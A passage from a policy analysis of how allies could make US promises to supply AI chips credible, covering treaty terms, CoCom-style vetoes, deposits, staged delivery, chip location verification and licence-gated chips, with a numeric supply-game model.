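Each of these devices works only if the government cannot easily remove it. Levy and Spiller studied this problem in the telephone industries of Argentina, Britain, Chile, Jamaica and the Philippines in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994). Telephone companies face hold-up too, since a government is tempted to keep prices low once the network exists. Levy and Spiller found that quite different kinds of regulation could attract investment, provided that there were limits on the regulator's discretion, obstacles to changing those limits, and a body such as an independent court to enforce them.

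Jamaica's governments usually controlled parliament and could change a statute quickly, so a statute alone gave investors little protection. In the late 1980s the government instead gave the telephone company a licence that guaranteed a return of 17.5% to 20% on shareholders' equity. The company could enforce the licence like a contract, with a final appeal to judges in London, and investment rose. Chile's laws were traditionally harder to change, so it could put detailed pricing rules in legislation. Argentina promised in 1990 that its newly privatised companies could raise prices with inflation, then banned such increases the next year.

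Five countries are too few to separate the effect of these institutions from changes in technology and demand, but the comparison still helps identify what American export promises lack. BIS rules limit what officials may do, but BIS can change them overnight and courts can seldom enforce them. An act of Congress would be much harder to change because Congress moves slowly. The act would protect an ally's supply only if it also limited revocations and is-informed letters, and let the licence holder go to court before running out of chips.

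## Bind it by agreements, money at stake and chip hardware

Foreign buyers have no vote in Congress, and a later Congress can repeal a law that protects them. Buyers can ask the US government for commitments outside American law, such as a treaty with a notice period, a deposit that the government loses if it stops supply, or limits on how far officials can control chips after delivery.

### What a supply agreement should contain

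After losing American fuel for its Tarapur reactors, India wanted firmer terms in the nuclear agreement it concluded with the United States in 2008. Washington promised to help India build up a fuel reserve. If supply was still interrupted, the two governments would jointly ask other suppliers, such as France and Russia, to restore it. But either side could end the agreement on one year's written notice, and President Bush told Congress that the fuel assurances were political commitments that did not legally bind the United States. An ally should therefore check both the text of a promise and how American officials describe it to Congress.

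The Canadian trade agreement that Judge Bowker opposed contained a useful rule for shortages. A country that restricted its energy exports had to leave the other with at least the same share of total supply as in the previous three years. A similar rule for chips would let Washington cut an ally's supply during a shortage, but by no more than in proportion to the fall in output. Suppose an ally has been getting 5% of an annual output of 10 million American-designed chips, or 500,000. If output fell to 8 million, the ally would still be guaranteed 400,000.

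Penalties are harder to write. Trade agreements usually penalize a breach by letting the injured country raise its own tariffs, which does little for a small buyer. Washington also maintains that it alone can judge its security needs. In December 2022, World Trade Organization panels ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs that Washington had defended on security grounds, and Washington rejected the rulings. A supply agreement should therefore list the emergencies that excuse a pause and provide for some payment that does not depend on Washington accepting a ruling.

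### A veto over sales or over cut-offs

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through CoCom, a committee in Paris that was not based on a treaty. Its members, 17 by the end, agreed on lists of goods to withhold, and a government that wanted to make an exception for a sale needed the consent of all the others. The United States objected to other members' sales more than anyone else did, but it also needed their consent for its own exceptions.

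CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia. They set control lists by consensus, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale. For sensitive items, a member can approve a sale that another member refused in the previous three years, but it has to tell the others.

Suppose five countries make a machine, and each independently has a 30% chance of approving its sale to a buyer. If all five must consent, as in CoCom, the buyer gets the machine 0.2% of the time. If each decides alone, the buyer needs only one willing seller and gets it 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). A threat to withhold the machine is therefore believable when all five must consent, but weak when each decides alone. The difference matters more for chip-making machines, which Dutch and Japanese companies also sell, than for the leading AI chips, which American companies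 design.

CoCom's veto bound governments, but companies could still cheat. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. It had misdescribed the machines to Japanese licensing officials. Congress later banned Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years.

A committee like CoCom, in which any member could veto a sale, would make a refusal to sell to China harder to bargain away. Under such a committee, Japan could have blocked the H200 sales that Washington approved. The vetoes would not help an ally that wants to buy chips, because any other member could delay its order. To protect supply, the agreement would have to let sales to members go ahead unless several governments agreed to stop them.

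The proposed Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, is only a partial solution. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the countries in the chip supply chain should export large quantities of the best chips only to states that meet international safety standards for advanced AI. A new international agency would help set the standards and monitor compliance. Members would begin with a registry of chips, which could start with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. They would then add random audits and a record of who was responsible for each chip, followed by security features on the chips. They would withhold chips from states outside the system only in the last phase.

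For an ally, the main gain would be a published test of eligibility that one government could not rewrite alone. A state that failed the test could regain access by complying. But Belfield's proposal would allow members to sell to a state that passed without requiring them to, so Washington could still refuse a licence for some other reason unless the agreement also forbade that. Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would give buyers more reason to smuggle chips or develop their own, could antagonise China, and might seem unfair because, like the nuclear treaty, it would divide countries into those that may have a technology and those that may not.

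### Whose money is at stake

A party that hands over something valuable, and will lose it by breaking the deal, has a reason to keep its word. The economist Oliver Williamson compared such arrangements to the exchange of hostages in a 1983 article on trade between companies. The best hostage is one the giver values highly and the receiver does not. In Williamson's example, a king with two daughters he loves equally should send the plainer one, because the other side will be less tempted to keep her.

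| Arrangement | What could be lost | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| The ally invests in the United States | The ally's American assets | The ally |
| The ally pays for chips in advance | The payment | The ally, unless a third party holds the money until delivery |
| Washington leaves a deposit in a third country | The deposit | Washington |
| American companies run their own chips in the ally's territory | Those chips | Washington, as far as it cares about the companies |
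| The ally builds, and Washington delivers, in stages | The current stage | Both, a little at a time |

Matching investment of the kind the Emirates promised binds the buyer, because once the money is in American data centres, Washington can also threaten to tax, freeze or regulate it. Investment still to come gives the buyer some leverage, because American workers and state governors want it. An ally that has agreed to invest should therefore tie each instalment to a delivery of chips.

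A deposit binds Washington if somebody else holds it. In 1981, for example, Iran agreed to keep at least $500 million in an account with a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank to pay American claimants. The account paid many awards, but Iran stopped topping it up in the 1990s. An ally should therefore insist on the full sum at the start. The holder also needs a clear test for releasing the money. If the ally receives the forfeited deposit, it gains by making an ordinary delay look like a breach. Sending the money to a neutral fund removes that temptation but leaves the ally uncompensated.

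Staged delivery needs no deposit. In the supply game, suppose the ally builds its data centre in two halves, half a round apart, and starts the second only if Washington has supplied the first. At each stage, Washington can extract 35 instead of 70, and it earns 10 by cooperating. The officials' discount factor of 0.665 for a whole round becomes √0.665, or about 0.82, for half a round. Keeping the promise is then worth 10/(1 − √0.665), or about 54, compared with 35 for breaking it.

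Staging a project can by itself make the promise credible, because Washington's next reward for keeping it comes sooner and there is less to take by breaking it. This works only if the first half of the project can run without the second and Washington has little hold over that half once its chips arrive. An ally that pays for the whole building and power connection first puts most of its money at risk before the first delivery.

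### Proving where a chip is

Agreements and financial penalties require some way to establish who broke the deal. Location verification can help an ally show that it has guarded its chips. A server at a known location sends a chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore over fibre within 4 milliseconds is no more than 400 kilometres away, far from China. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip has moved, because networks are often slow.

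The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the software would cost under $1 million and running the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. They think the method is feasible within about a year. Developers have tested a basic version on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is building its own version for Blackwell chips.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". By November Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, was describing private talks in which Nvidia staff had said they could of course track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

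On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and supplies records for BIS audits. That is fewer than the 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone, according to the central estimate.

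Smugglers can evade the checks by diverting chips before anyone installs them or by taking them offline, though Burga argues that going offline would at least alert inspectors. A fast private line can make a chip look closer than it is if the system assumes ordinary internet speeds. Smugglers could also extract a chip's secret key and have another device answer for it, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the main security problem. Physical checks can back up the timing. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking chips at random and giving their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy.

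஁Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal who is using it. A server in Malaysia can pass every check while a company in Beijing rents it, which is the problem the November 2026 rule addresses. An ally would also need to audit its cloud companies' customers. It should ask for access to the location records, since Malaysia could not enforce the controls without knowing who had imported the chips.

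### Chips that need a licence to run

An operating licence would let officials stop a chip from working after delivery. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence in the form of a small file, digitally signed by a regulator, that allows one particular chip to run for a set number of clock cycles. The chip counts down the cycles and halts when they run out, unless its owner has loaded another licence. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.

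Petrie thought in 2024 that a software update could add a basic version to existing chips within a year. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates a stronger version, tamper-resistant metering of a chip's work, as still needing research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment. If development had started in April 2026, when Ansari wrote, such chips would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. H100s already have counters that could serve as meters, but these were designed to find faults, not to resist a hostile owner.

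The weak points are the software, the keys and the meter. An owner might load an older version of the software that lacks the restriction, reuse a licence, or tamper with the meter's count. A thief who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences to anyone. Petrie expects physical attacks to be expensive to repeat on thousands of chips, so the expense would be a bigger obstacle for a large data centre than for a small laboratory.

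Nvidia opposes any feature that would let someone disable a chip remotely without its user's consent (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). A renewable licence is harsher than such a kill switch in one respect, because the data centre stops if an understaffed office is late with renewals, even if no official sends a command.

### Sharing the switch

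A remote cut-off would make threats less damaging for officials to carry out. In the earlier example, they let a violator go because punishment would lose them 30 and gain them only about 20. If they could disable only the smuggled chips and leave the rest of the trade alone, the loss might fall to 15, and they would punish.

The same switch would make promises harder to believe, because Washington could threaten to turn off the chips an ally already has as well as withhold the next delivery. If the running chips are worth another 50 to the ally, Washington could demand 120 instead of 70, and the penalty needed to make it keep its promise would rise from 10.3 to 60.3. The ally would need to be 67% confident in that promise before building, up from 43%.

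Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a chip could accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that disabling it would require all of them to refuse. If three states would each independently join an unjustified cut-off with a probability of 0.3, all three would do so only 2.7% of the time. To protect against a stolen key, Petrie considers requiring several regulators to sign each licence, but that would let any one of them stop the chip, much like CoCom's veto.

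Sharing control of the licences among several states weakens the threat to shut chips off, as requiring extra signatures in Washington does, because any one state could keep a real smuggler's chips running. Drafters could let any one state revoke the licences of chips that fail a location check or go missing in an inspection, while chips at their declared address would keep running unless all the states refused to license them.

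They could also limit what the switch can do. Aarne and Petrie describe a chip that works only near an approved server, so the server's owner can restrict a region but not a single customer within it. Another option is to let small groups of chips always run. The simplest protection is a stock of unused licences. Petrie treats stockpiling as a way to evade control, but an ally holding a year's licences would in effect have a year's notice of any cut-off.

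### Lessons from a harder promise

*Demonstrating Restraint* examines a more difficult commitment, an American promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. It distinguishes losses that a government takes on whatever it does later from losses that depend on whether it keeps its word. The first kind reassures nobody in this setting, since an aggressive government would gladly accept them to avoid being attacked before it could carry out its plans. The second kind can change what the government wants to do if the losses are large enough.

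The paper argues that even those penalties may fail, because the gains from breaking the promise may grow until the penalty looks trivial, or because the people in charge, or their aims, may change. It concludes that restraint is hard to make credible if rivals are certain the United States will gain overwhelming power, and easier if they are unsure of that or of American intentions.

Both problems affect supply promises too, but less severely. If chips became more valuable and every payoff in the supply game doubled, the gap would also double, to 20.6, so an ally should tie the deposit to the price of chips. Supply is otherwise the easier case, because Washington continues to need customers and an ally risks its money rather than its survival.

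According to the paper, a government could also wait until it got its deposit back and then break its word. An ally should therefore ask for a deposit that stays in place for as long as the ally depends on American chips. One of the paper's more speculative ideas, which avoids tying up cash, is for the United States to keep some of its own AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize them if Washington broke its promise. The American companies' share of the planned Emirati campus could partly serve this purpose, though seizing it would drive away other investors.

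### A package for an ally

In the supply game, officials with a discount factor of 0.665 break their promise unless they would lose at least 10.3 by doing so. An ally might ask for three things to make the loss that large, again with invented numbers.

- A deposit of 5. A bank in a third country pays it to the ally if deliveries stop for any reason outside an agreed list. Washington loses the money at once, so it counts in full.
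- One year's notice, during which deliveries continue. Suppose this lets the ally adapt part of its building and raise its value with other suppliers' chips from 30 to 34. Washington can then extract 66 instead of 70, so the notice is worth 4.
- A treaty penalty of 6. Arbitrators take a round to award it, and there is a 60% chance that Washington pays. For today's officials it is worth 6 × 0.6 × 0.665, or about 2.4.

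Together these come to 11.4, just enough to cover the gap. The treaty penalty is nominally the largest but adds the least, because officials who may soon leave care little about a later penalty. The package also reduces what the ally would lose from a breach, so the ally needs only about 31% confidence to build instead of 43%.

A change of government is a harder test, so the table shows the gap for four sets of officials and the deposit the ally would need in each case if the notice period and treaty penalty stayed the same. The last column assumes the ally has also spent 5 on the flexible design described earlier, which limits what Washington can extract to 50 before any notice.

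| Who is deciding | Gap | Covered by the package | Deposit needed | Deposit needed with flexible design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials with a 70% chance of still deciding next round | 10.3 | 11.4 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Officials whose chance has fallen to 50% | 31.9 | 10.7 | 26.2 | 6.2 |
| A new government that gains only 10 a round from cooperation, with a 70% chance of staying | 40.1 | 11.4 | 33.8 | 13.8 |
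| Officials certain to leave after this round | 50 | 9 | 46 | 26 |

The original package works only in the first row. With a flexible design, a deposit of 14 is enough for the second and third rows too. Congress would have to authorise the deposit, which is nearly a quarter of the 60 the ally spends on its data centre.

Officials who are certain to leave need either a very large deposit or a notice period longer than their remaining time in office. With long notice, the cut-off would begin under their successors, who could cancel it, so the ally has less reason to give in to the threat. A newly elected government that values cooperation as its predecessor did is much less of a risk. If it has a 90% chance of still deciding next round, keeping the promise is worth about 138 to it, and there is no gap for a deposit to cover. The deposit could therefore start small and grow towards the end of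 a presidential term, provided Washington pays the later instalments in advance.

A new president might also withdraw from the agreement. The agreement should define withdrawal without a year's notice as a breach, and the bank should hold the deposit under a separate contract that remains in force if the agreement ends.

None of this would be enough if Washington alone controlled the chips' operating licences. The running chips would add 50 to every gap, and even with a flexible design, the ally would need a deposit of about 64 to cover the new government in the third row. That is more than its whole data centre costs. The ally should refuse such chips unless other states share the power to license them or it holds a stock of licences.

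If Washington will not pay a deposit of 14, the ally can build in two equal stages. The gap is then zero in the first row, about 3 in the second and 8 in the third, even without a deposit, notice or treaty penalty. It would remain large, at 25, only for officials certain to leave before the next stage, and the ally could wait for their successors before starting to build.
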